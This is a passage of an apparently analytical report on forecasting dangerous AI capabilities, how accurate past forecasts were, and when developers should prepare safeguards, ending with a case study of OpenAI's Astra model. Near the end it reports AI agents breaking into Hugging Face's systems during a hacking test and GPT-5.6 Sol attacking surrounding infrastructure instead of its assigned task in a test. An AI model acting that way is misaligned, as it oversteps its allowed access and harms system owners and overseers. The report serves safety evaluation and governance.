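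This matters most when models can get near-perfect scores on the test before they reach the dangerous-capability threshold. A very low score on a biology exam is fairly good evidence that a model can't guide a novice through the work, but a near-perfect score is much weaker evidence that it can, as the laboratory trial showed. Once its models score near the top, the developer loses an easy way to argue that they lack the capability, but still doesn't know whether they are dangerous. It can write a harder exam, but must run its older and smaller models on the new questions before it has a trend to extrapolate.

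Low scores can mislead too. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. With new scaffolding, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A developer with an indicative threshold of 50% would have placed the model below the threshold in the first test and above it in the second.

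Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish that a model has a capability but can't rule one out. They also doubt that simpler "precursor" skills will always appear early enough to give warning, because a single improvement could produce the precursor and the dangerous skill together. If they are right, a forecast that the next model will fail every proxy task is weak support for an inability argument. They allow one exception, which is that testers could in principle show that an existing model adds no risk of misuse if they were better than any attacker at bringing out its abilities. This would require keeping the model's weights from being stolen. The exception doesn't help a developer before training, because testers need a model to examine.

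### Who decides, and by what standard

Even with perfect measurements, developers would have to decide how much help counts as "meaningful", and OpenAI's definition gives no number. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be designed to detect. The laboratory trial is reassuring by that standard, since its intervals end at 2.62. But if a developer considered a doubling meaningful, the trial would not rule one out.

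Developers can use human experts as a reference point. The Frontier Model Forum says that if novices using a model still perform well below expert level on an important skill, this can count as evidence that the skill remains a bottleneck. That reasoning assumes that people become dangerous only when they approach expert level. The Forum also says that deciding which score should cause concern is one of the hardest parts of these assessments, and that there is no consensus on how to turn simulation results into estimates of real-world risk.

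At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes the first decision. It reads the test results and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", which also considers how reliable the tests are. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Experts could reasonably disagree about the same scores, so a forecaster who wants to know which safeguards the company will require has to predict these people's decision as well as the model's ability.

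The standard may also change while the model is in training, so a developer could plan a run under one definition and have to judge the finished model under another. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. The perplexity limits that OpenAI later proposed would express part of the threshold in units that a scaling law can predict, but someone would still have to decide which perplexity is dangerous.

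### Adding the uncertainties

Errors in the forecast score combine with doubt about which score is dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a developer expects its next model to score 70 out of 100 on a hacking test, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Its experts think a model becomes dangerous at a score of about 80. They are unsure about this, with a standard deviation of 12 points, because the test is only a proxy. If both errors follow a normal distribution and are independent, their variances add:

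P(dangerous) = Φ((70 − 80)/√(8² + 12²)) = Φ(−0.69) ≈ 24%

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. The table shows what happens when the developer reduces one uncertainty or the other.

| Standard deviation of the score forecast | Standard deviation of the dangerous score | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 12 points | 24% |
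| 4 points | 12 points | 21% |
| 0 (exact forecast) | 12 points | 20% |
| 8 points | 6 points | 16% |
| 8 points | 0 (exact mapping) | 11% |

An exact forecast of the score would lower the chance only from 24% to 20%, while halving the uncertainty about the mapping would lower it to 16%. In this example, a developer would learn more from another realistic trial than from a better scaling law. Reducing uncertainty lowers the chance here only because the expected score is below 80, and would raise it if the expected score were above 80.

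The two errors may also be related. If the developer adds far more training on long tasks with tools, the model could score higher than expected. It could also become dangerous at a lower score than before, because it is better at carrying out a complete attack. With a correlation of −0.5 between the model's score and the score at which it becomes dangerous, the chance in the example rises from 24% to 28%.

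### When a developer cannot rule a level out

A developer with this much doubt may be unable to tell which side of a threshold its model is on, as when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Such a finding means the company can no longer defend an inability argument, but it does not show that the model has the capability. If the company then applies the safeguards for the higher level, the uncertainty has the same practical effect as a positive test.

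Suppose the developer in the example treats its model as dangerous unless the chance of danger is below 5%. After the test, the only remaining uncertainty is the 12-point uncertainty about the score at which a model becomes dangerous. The chance of danger is then below 5% only if the model scores less than about 60. Before training, the forecast gives an 89% chance that the model will score higher than that and the developer will be unable to rule out danger, although the chance that the model is actually dangerous is only 24%. If better trials reduced the 12-point uncertainty to 6 points, the cutoff would rise to about 70, and the chance of being unable to rule out danger would fall to about half.

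The main argument for such a rule is that missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about trial design, and add that "no significant difference" is evidence of safety only if the study also shows that any effect is too small to matter. The Frontier Model Forum similarly reports that developers may test more models than necessary to avoid missing a dangerous capability.

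The rule also has drawbacks. It treats a model just above the cutoff the same as one far beyond the threshold, although the second may need much stronger protection. A developer under commercial pressure could also avoid an inconvenient finding by choosing an easier standard of proof. One safeguard is to write down, before the test, which results would rule the level out.

Such findings also make forecasts harder to score. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a model will reach Critical and the developer then announces that it can't rule Critical out, nobody knows whether the model reached it. A developer therefore needs two forecasts for each threshold, one for what the model can do and one for what the company will be able to show. What the company can show determines which safeguards its own rules will require, and its announcement can settle only the second forecast.

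## How forecasts made in advance turned out

Most accuracy figures come from backtests. Researchers who run a backtest already know the results, so they can keep adjusting the method until it does well. Forecasts made before anyone knows the outcome are a harder test, but people have made few of them about dangerous capabilities. In several cases the organisers published the forecasts only together with the outcome, so readers have to trust the organisers' records.

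### Six ways to predict the best score

In the most systematic attempt, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to predict the frontier, meaning the best score any model would have reached by a given date.

They compared six methods, which combine two inputs with three routes to a score. The input x is either a model's training compute or its release date. The direct route is an S-shaped curve from the input to the score:

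score = σ(ax + b)

The other two routes first predict a general measure of ability, z, with a straight line, and then convert it into a score:

z = cx + d
score = σ(ez + f)

For z, they tried the first factor from Ruan and colleagues' method, which is close to an average of benchmark scores. They also tried Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. They fitted the straight line only to frontier models. They fitted the S-curve to all models because they expected the same relationship between ability and scores to hold across all of them.

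Pimpale and colleagues used release date as a predictor because it is a proxy for growing budgets and improving methods, and because developers always publish it, though it does not itself make a model more capable. When they used compute, they corrected for small models trained for a long time by using the Chinchilla formula to find the smallest compute budget that would give the same loss.

The backtest split 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size and predicted each group from the earlier ones. The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models on six benchmarks, in percentage points. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

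| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The combination of release date and the first factor gave the smallest error, but small differences in the table mean little because each group contained few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best combination, release date and Elo. They used release date because most developers had stopped publishing their training compute, and Elo because nearly every frontier model had a rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores.

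### The predictions for January 2026

They applied this method to three tests of agents. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real software problems from GitHub. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and work at the level of human experts gets 1.

Each forecast depends on how hard people try to get good results from a model. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models with simple agent software that gave them two command lines and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with this software and 62.2% with the best public software. They therefore made a low forecast from their own runs and a high one that also used the best published scores. For January 2026, the low and high forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, and 55% and 66%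 on Cybench. RE-Bench had only a low forecast, 0.73.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 as 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified (software problems), 82% on Cybench (hacking) and 1.13 on RE-Bench. The high forecasts were thus 6 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Their root mean square error was about 12 points, a little more than the 9.5 in the backtest. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low, but the comparison is unfair because the forecast assumed simple agent software and the outcome comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems.

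The forecast error on SWE-Bench Verified may come from the benchmark itself. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall, because other analyses put the share of faulty questions at 5% to 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores. Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026, and a 6-point error on it is weak evidence about the forecasting method.

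Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach certain scores. Their best guess for 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 came out in February, two months before the interval began. The perfect score covers only 35 of the 40 challenges, but solving one of the other five would have been enough to reach 90%.

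For expert level on RE-Bench, they also forecast December 2026. A model reached that level by the end of 2025, at least on five of the problems. This is within their 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years is likely to include the actual date, but it gives a developer little help in scheduling work on safeguards.

Pimpale and colleagues calculated these intervals by drawing 10,000 random samples from their data and refitting the curves to each. The intervals show how much the forecasts depend on which models were in the data, but they can't account for a change that the data do not contain. Almost all of the models predate the shift to reasoning models, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative.

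### The same year, forecast by a crowd

Epoch AI's figures come from a survey in which the AI Digest, an online publication, asked 421 people for forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts of 88% on SWE-Bench Verified and 62% on Cybench were slightly less accurate than the fitted curves. On RE-Bench they predicted 1.1, which was very close to the outcome.

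The survey also covered OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. For OSWorld, the median forecast was 60%, and the best model reached 72.6%. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. That accuracy was partly luck, because the median among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model was about 30% below the result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it.

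Some respondents said they forecast low Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid reporting a high hacking score, which would bring scrutiny. This concern is reasonable when forecasting a published result rather than a capability, but in 2025 it pushed their forecasts in the wrong direction.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, some specialists and others superforecasters. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI questions that have since resolved, three about benchmarks and one about a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the specialists had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, a probability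 of 2.3%.

Participants in the tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not expect slow progress in every field. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was more accurate by about one standard deviation, enough to match the formula but not clearly beat it.

A later panel made a larger error on a question about biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. Most of them expected that no model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.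 The timing matters because the median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if a model could match the virologists.

By contrast, forecasters overestimated what people would do with the models. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the panel expected 27% of those with language models to finish the core tasks, but 5.2% did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median superforecaster predicted 16% and the median virologist 40%. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, but the virologists' expertise clearly did not prevent a large error. Someone who combined a forecast of the test score with a forecast of its practical effect could have made two large errors that partly cancelled out.

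The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel also underestimated benchmark scores. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

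The experts' forecasts were too low, but by less than the apparent four years of progress in weeks suggests. A reader noted in a comment on the post that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The difference between a score of 14% and one of 33% is therefore about three problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts and superforecasters forecast METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey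 closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, and the median expert not until 2030.

People who follow these trends closely have also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its author's forecast that the time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours, so the forecast already allowed for some acceleration, but a month later the author considered it too low.

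### A cyber trend that kept speeding up

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that AI models' time horizons for hacking were doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made the figure public. In February 2026, AISI revised its internal estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024.

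The revision makes a large difference to a plan. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. From that starting point, the 80% time horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year if it doubled every eight months, and about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Two new models then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview always completed all six of the tasks that take experts over eight hours, and that GPT-5.5 always completed five. AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests, which lowers scores. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

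Before these models arrived, the estimate of 4.7 months had looked solid because leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check measures only how consistent past models were with each other, and the next two could still depart from the pattern.

Anyone who had extended either curve to plan their defences would have expected weaker models than the ones that appeared. AISI calls its fitted curve neither a prediction nor a law, so it is harsh to count this as a failed forecast. METR's older trend, in which the length of software tasks doubled every seven months, also predicted slower progress than occurred. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached the predicted task length one to three months early.

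Scoring such forecasts is difficult because the tests change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and its estimates for existing models changed. A forecast made on the old tasks needs converting before anyone can compare it with a result on the new ones.

### The direction of the errors

The table lists the main forecasts by the date they were made. "Too low" means the models turned out to be more capable than the forecaster expected.

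| Date | Forecaster and method | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result | Gold level in July 2025 | Too low |
| Months before April 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters | A model matches top virologists after 2030 | Matched by April 2025 | Too low |
| About a year before the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey, median | 88% on SWE-Bench Verified | 80.9% | Too high |
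| Same | Same | 62% on Cybench | 82% | Too low |
| Same | Same | 1.1 on RE-Bench | 1.13 on five of seven problems | Almost none |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, release date to Elo to score | 87% on SWE-Bench Verified | 80.9% | Too high |
| Same | Same | 66% on Cybench | 82% | Too low |
| Same | Same, simple agent software | 0.73 on RE-Bench | 1.13 on five of seven problems | Too low |
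| After August 2025 | Parry and colleagues, experts and superforecasters | 27% of novices succeed with models | 5.2% | Too high |
| November 2025 | AISI, trend (not offered as a prediction) | Cyber horizon doubles every 8 months | Faster | Too low |
| November to December 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | At least 33% | Too low |
| April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Longest 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |

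Most of the errors are underestimates. The exceptions are SWE-Bench Verified, where faulty tests may have held scores down, and the laboratory trial, which measured people. But in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the group's own forecasters did worst on questions where they had overestimated progress, one on SWE-Bench Verified and two on RE-Bench.

The failures in the table are also not all independent. Reasoning models arrived at the end of 2024 and improved scores in mathematics, programming and hacking together, so one missed development could account for several rows. A forecaster who adds a correction for past underestimates is assuming that there will be another such surprise, which is the more cautious assumption for a safety argument.

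Forecast ranges were more reliable than central estimates. In the AI Digest survey, respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained the result. The share was 87% for SWE-Bench Verified and 70% for Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. However, everyone was predicting the same five results, and fewer than half of the respondents gave a range.

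It is hard to say whether accuracy has improved since 2023. The 2025 survey looks much more accurate than the 2022 tournament, but it asked different people and looked only one year ahead instead of two or three. The forecasts of the institute's expert panel were still too low at the end of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026 if the trend continues. Methods have improved, since forecasters now state a formula and backtest it, but Pimpale and colleagues' formula came only slightly closer than the median forecast of a few hundred interested people, by 1 point on SWE-Bench Verified and 4 points on Cybench. Showing real progress would require applying the same method to the same kind of question every year and publishing each forecast in advance.

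### Forecasts for one planned model

Nearly every forecast in the table is about when a model from any company will reach a given level, but a developer choosing a safety argument needs to know what its own next model will be able to do. Suppose five companies each have an independent 20% chance of reaching a threshold this year. The chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If a company used that correct forecast for the whole field as the probability for its own model, its estimate would be more than three times too high.

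The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues shows the same problem. When they used a single measure to predict the scores of all the models, not just the best ones, release date had the largest error, at 14.6 points, followed by compute at 10.2, Elo at 8.0 and the first factor at 6.8. Release dates work for forecasting the frontier because some company usually has a strong new model, but they don't show which company. A developer that leads the field can use frontier forecasts more directly, since its next model may well set the new record.

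Three questions in the AI Digest survey concerned a single developer. Respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels by the end of 2025, under the four-level scale in its 2023 framework. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy moving from low to medium, and 30% for biological and similar weapons moving from medium to high. All three increases happened. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but they resemble a developer's own decision more closely than the survey's other questions do.

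Epoch AI thinks respondents got the biology question wrong mainly because they misjudged the second half of the definition. Many argued, correctly in Epoch AI's view, that models would struggle to invent new threats, but a model could also qualify by helping people with basic training create a known one. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025, which shows that a forecast tied to a company's thresholds can become unresolvable if the company changes them.

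Capabilities can differ between versions of the same model. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A developer that had forecast only the earlier checkpoint's capabilities would have missed this result.

Outside evaluators have begun to use forecasts in safety assessments. When METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked whether the model fitted the existing trend and then projected an upper bound on performance over the next six months. Over six months, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 if they double every seven months, and by a factor of 2.7 if they double every 4.2 months, as AISI estimated from METR's data since late 2024. Many of METR's checks also relied on assurances from OpenAI, for instance that METR had not overlooked any way to get better performance from the model.

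None of the forecasts in the table comes from a developer. OpenAI and Meta have published forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3, but these covered short programming problems and school science questions. No developer appears to have published, before training a model, the probability that it would cross a dangerous-capability threshold, although OpenAI's 2023 framework listed forecasting among its purposes. A developer knows its own compute budget, data and early results, which the panels had to guess, but outsiders cannot check whether this knowledge makes its forecasts any better. A developer worried about revealing its plans could give an outside evaluator a dated forecast to publish once the model is public.

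## Choosing which safety argument to prepare

Suppose a developer has a forecast for its next model and is concerned about one capability threshold. Before training, it has to decide whether to rely on an inability argument or start building the safeguards it would need if the model crossed that threshold.

### A cut-off for the forecast

Let p be the probability that the model crosses the threshold, c the loss from preparing the safeguards in advance, and d the loss from crossing the threshold without them. Both losses can be measured in months of delay.

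| | Model stays below the threshold | Model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer prepares the safeguards | c | c |
| Developer prepares only the inability argument | 0 | d |

Preparing costs c whatever happens, while not preparing costs p × d on average. The developer should therefore prepare when c is less than p × d, which means when

p > c/d

Preparation is worthwhile when the probability of crossing the threshold exceeds the loss from preparing needlessly divided by the loss from being unprepared. Meteorologists use the same rule to decide, for example, when the risk of frost justifies protecting a crop.

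As an invented example, a developer predicts that its next model will score 45 on a hacking test, and a score of 60 would rule out an inability argument. Preparing takes one month and being unprepared costs six, so the cut-off is 1/6, or about 17%. If the forecast has a standard error of 15 points and its errors follow a normal distribution,

P(score of 60 or more) = 1 − Φ((60 − 45)/15) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16%

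This is just under the cut-off, so the developer can rely on the inability argument. With a standard error of 20 points, the probability is 23%, and the developer should prepare the safeguards. The less accurate forecast calls for more preparation because the model is more likely to be much better than expected.

The table extends the example to other standard errors. An error of 4 points is about the average for the OLMo ladder, and an error of 12 points is close to that of Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for 2025.

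| Standard error | Chance of crossing if the forecast is 45 | Average delay without preparation | Lowest forecast that calls for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Under 0.1% | Almost none | 56 |
| 12 points | 11% | 0.6 months | 48 |
| 15 points | 16% | 1.0 months (just under) | 45.5 |
| 20 points | 23% | 1.4 months | 41 |

The accuracy a forecast needs therefore depends on how far it is from the threshold. A developer that predicts a score of 20 can tolerate a standard error of 20 points, since its model would have a 2% chance of reaching 60. A developer that predicts 58 should prepare even if its standard error is 4 points, because its model has a 31% chance of reaching 60. Greater accuracy changes the decision only for predictions between these two.

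If the chance of crossing the threshold is 16%, a better forecast could save a developer at most about 0.8 months on average. With perfect foresight, the developer would prepare only when the model was going to cross, and would lose an average of 0.16 months. Without foresight, it would lose an average of 0.95 months even if it made the best choice. The maximum saving is nearly the same when the standard error is 20.

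These results depend heavily on how much time the developer would take to prepare and how much it would lose by being unprepared, which may both be harder to estimate than the score. If being unprepared would lose it 3 months instead of 6, the cut-off rises to 33%, and if it would lose 24 months, the cut-off falls to 4%. A systematic error in the forecast would also change the results. Most advance forecasts turned out too low. If a developer raised its estimate from 45 to 50 for this reason and kept the standard error at 15, its estimated chance of crossing the threshold would be 25%.

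Counting in months also leaves out harm to other people. An unprepared company loses time, but strangers may lose much more if someone misuses the model or it attacks their systems. A company that counts only its own delay will set its cut-off too high. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi discusses damage from OpenAI's training runs and accepts that the right amount of expected damage is not zero, if the company can easily pay for it and does. He treats damage without a limit as a very different case. In the formula, potential catastrophes make d so large that the cut-off drops below any probability a forecaster could honestly defend, so the developer should prepare regardless of the forecast.

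### Four strategies

A developer can apply the rule in several ways. The table uses the forecast with a 23% chance of crossing.

| Strategy | Average delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the inability argument | 1.4 months | A six-month delay if the model crosses |
| Prepare both arguments | 1 month | 77% chance that the safeguards were unnecessary |
| Assume the higher level | 1 month | The developer also runs the safeguards on a model that may not need them |
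| Wait for a test partway through training | 0.7 to 1 month | The model may do harm before the test, or the test may be wrong |

A developer that prepares both arguments still tests the finished model and can release it without the extra restrictions if the results support an inability argument. OpenAI did something similar for biology in June 2025. As its models approached the High threshold, it set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls.

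Assuming the higher level means applying the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that the model needs them. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This makes a wrong inability argument much less likely, but the safeguards have running costs. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Restrictions also hinder users with good reasons to ask for hacking help, such as companies looking for flaws in their own software.

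The figures for waiting assume that a test halfway through the run leaves enough time to reduce the delay from six months to three. If the test is always right, the average delay is 0.23 × 3, or about 0.7 months, which is better than preparing at the start. Now suppose the test misses a third of the models that will cross and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that won't. The average delay becomes

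0.23 × (2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6) + 0.77 × 0.10 × 1 ≈ 1.0 months

and waiting has almost no advantage. Waiting also works only for safeguards that the developer can build during the run, so it is a poor strategy for the security of the training environment.

With several thresholds, the developer can apply the rule to each one. In the earlier forecast, the model had a 90% chance of reaching at least High in cybersecurity and a 25% chance of reaching Critical. The High safeguards are clearly worth preparing. If the additional work for Critical takes one month and being without it would mean losing six, the developer should do that as well. If the work takes four months and being without it would mean losing twelve, the 25% chance is below the cut-off of 33%, so the rule does not justify the work. The developer might instead start only on the parts that take longest to arrange, such as a secured cluster.

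### What company policies require

OpenAI's 2023 framework included forecasting future risks, to give the company time to develop safety and security measures. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, it called for dangerous-capability evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods, so a run can count as larger without using more hardware. The evaluations included versions of the model fine-tuned for the dangerous capabilities. The framework also set separate thresholds for deploying a model and for training it further, which thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A developer needs separate thresholds because being unprepared has different consequences for each decision.

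In its 2025 revision, OpenAI concentrated on the safeguards it expected more capable future models to need. This preparation still relies on expected progress, but it doesn't require anyone to give the probability that a particular model will cross a threshold.

Anthropic's 2023 policy used wider steps, with evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* criticises this spacing and suggests that a dangerous change could happen within a threefold increase. It cites in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase. A threefold range could fall entirely between tests spaced fourfold apart, but not between tests at every doubling. But one ability that emerged over a fivefold range is weak evidence about how fast dangerous ones appear.

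Another problem with both schedules is that someone has to measure effective compute. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, although OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. A schedule based on unadjusted compute would not have required a new evaluation for GPT-5, and one based on effective compute would have required it only if OpenAI had correctly estimated the gains from post-training.

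Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. By the formula above, a company that would continue without safeguards faces less delay, so it has less reason to prepare if it counts only delay, even though the risk to everyone else would be greater.

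The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached.

Forecasts play a larger part in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for developers whose models are still well behind the best. It leaves many numbers blank for each developer to fill in. In outline, the developer would:

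1. Fit scaling laws to estimate how much training compute its models would need to exceed a first set of benchmark thresholds, and regularly report these estimates to its chief executive and an outside auditor.
2. Once a model exceeds them, write a "pre-scaleup safety case" before training its leading models further. This uses test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour to justify a certain amount of additional training. An outside organisation has to approve it.
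3. Repeat the full evaluation for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months to account for better post-training.
4. Halt development at the approved limit. The developer would also halt if, four weeks after starting an evaluation, it could not confirm that its security matched the model's capabilities.

A developer could calculate the justification in the second step with the methods described earlier. Suppose its test follows the Llama-2 curve for two-digit multiplication, its current model scores 20%, and 60% is the danger line. The curve reaches 60% at 6.4 times the current compute. Four times the compute gives a score of 49%, which is below the line, but the model would cross it if later post-training helped as much as another doubling of compute. To leave room for that doubling, the developer could scale up compute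 by at most 3.2 times.

The calculation must also allow for errors in the curve. With a standard error of 12 points, a model with four times the compute would have about a 17% chance of scoring 60% or more, even without better post-training. METR asks for strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, including a safety margin, so a reviewer might well reject the fourfold increase. The template does not give a probability at which the reviewer should refuse, so two developers with the same forecast could make different decisions.

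### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to make this choice during development in the summer of 2026. That February, it had treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, and it had since assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High too. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of the models involved.

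OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

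Some of this work took weeks. OpenAI reported pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and said its research suffered great cost and delays. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, three weeks after the announcement. These delays can't all be attributed to being unprepared, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face. It would have needed much of the new security even if Astra had stayed below Critical.

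On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

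A forecast of the ExploitBench score alone would have been little help, because Astra had saturated the test and may have seen some of the answers. The stronger evidence came from attacks on real software, the kind of result that is hardest to predict with scaling laws. OpenAI's decision in August to assume the higher level turned out to be right, and it put the stricter rules in place more than three weeks before the company had enough evidence for a designation.

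OpenAI's announcements don't give any probability that the company assigned to Critical before training Astra. If preparing early would have taken one month and being unprepared for a Critical model would have lost six, a 17% probability of Critical would have justified moving the work into secured environments before the run. OpenAI had prepared in advance for High capability in biology, but in cybersecurity it was still moving workloads into the secured environments after finding that the model might be Critical.

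The argument for releasing Astra then rested on safeguards. In tests of ways to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of attempts without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. At launch, OpenAI reported that it had strengthened protections against misuse and against harmful actions by the model. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities.

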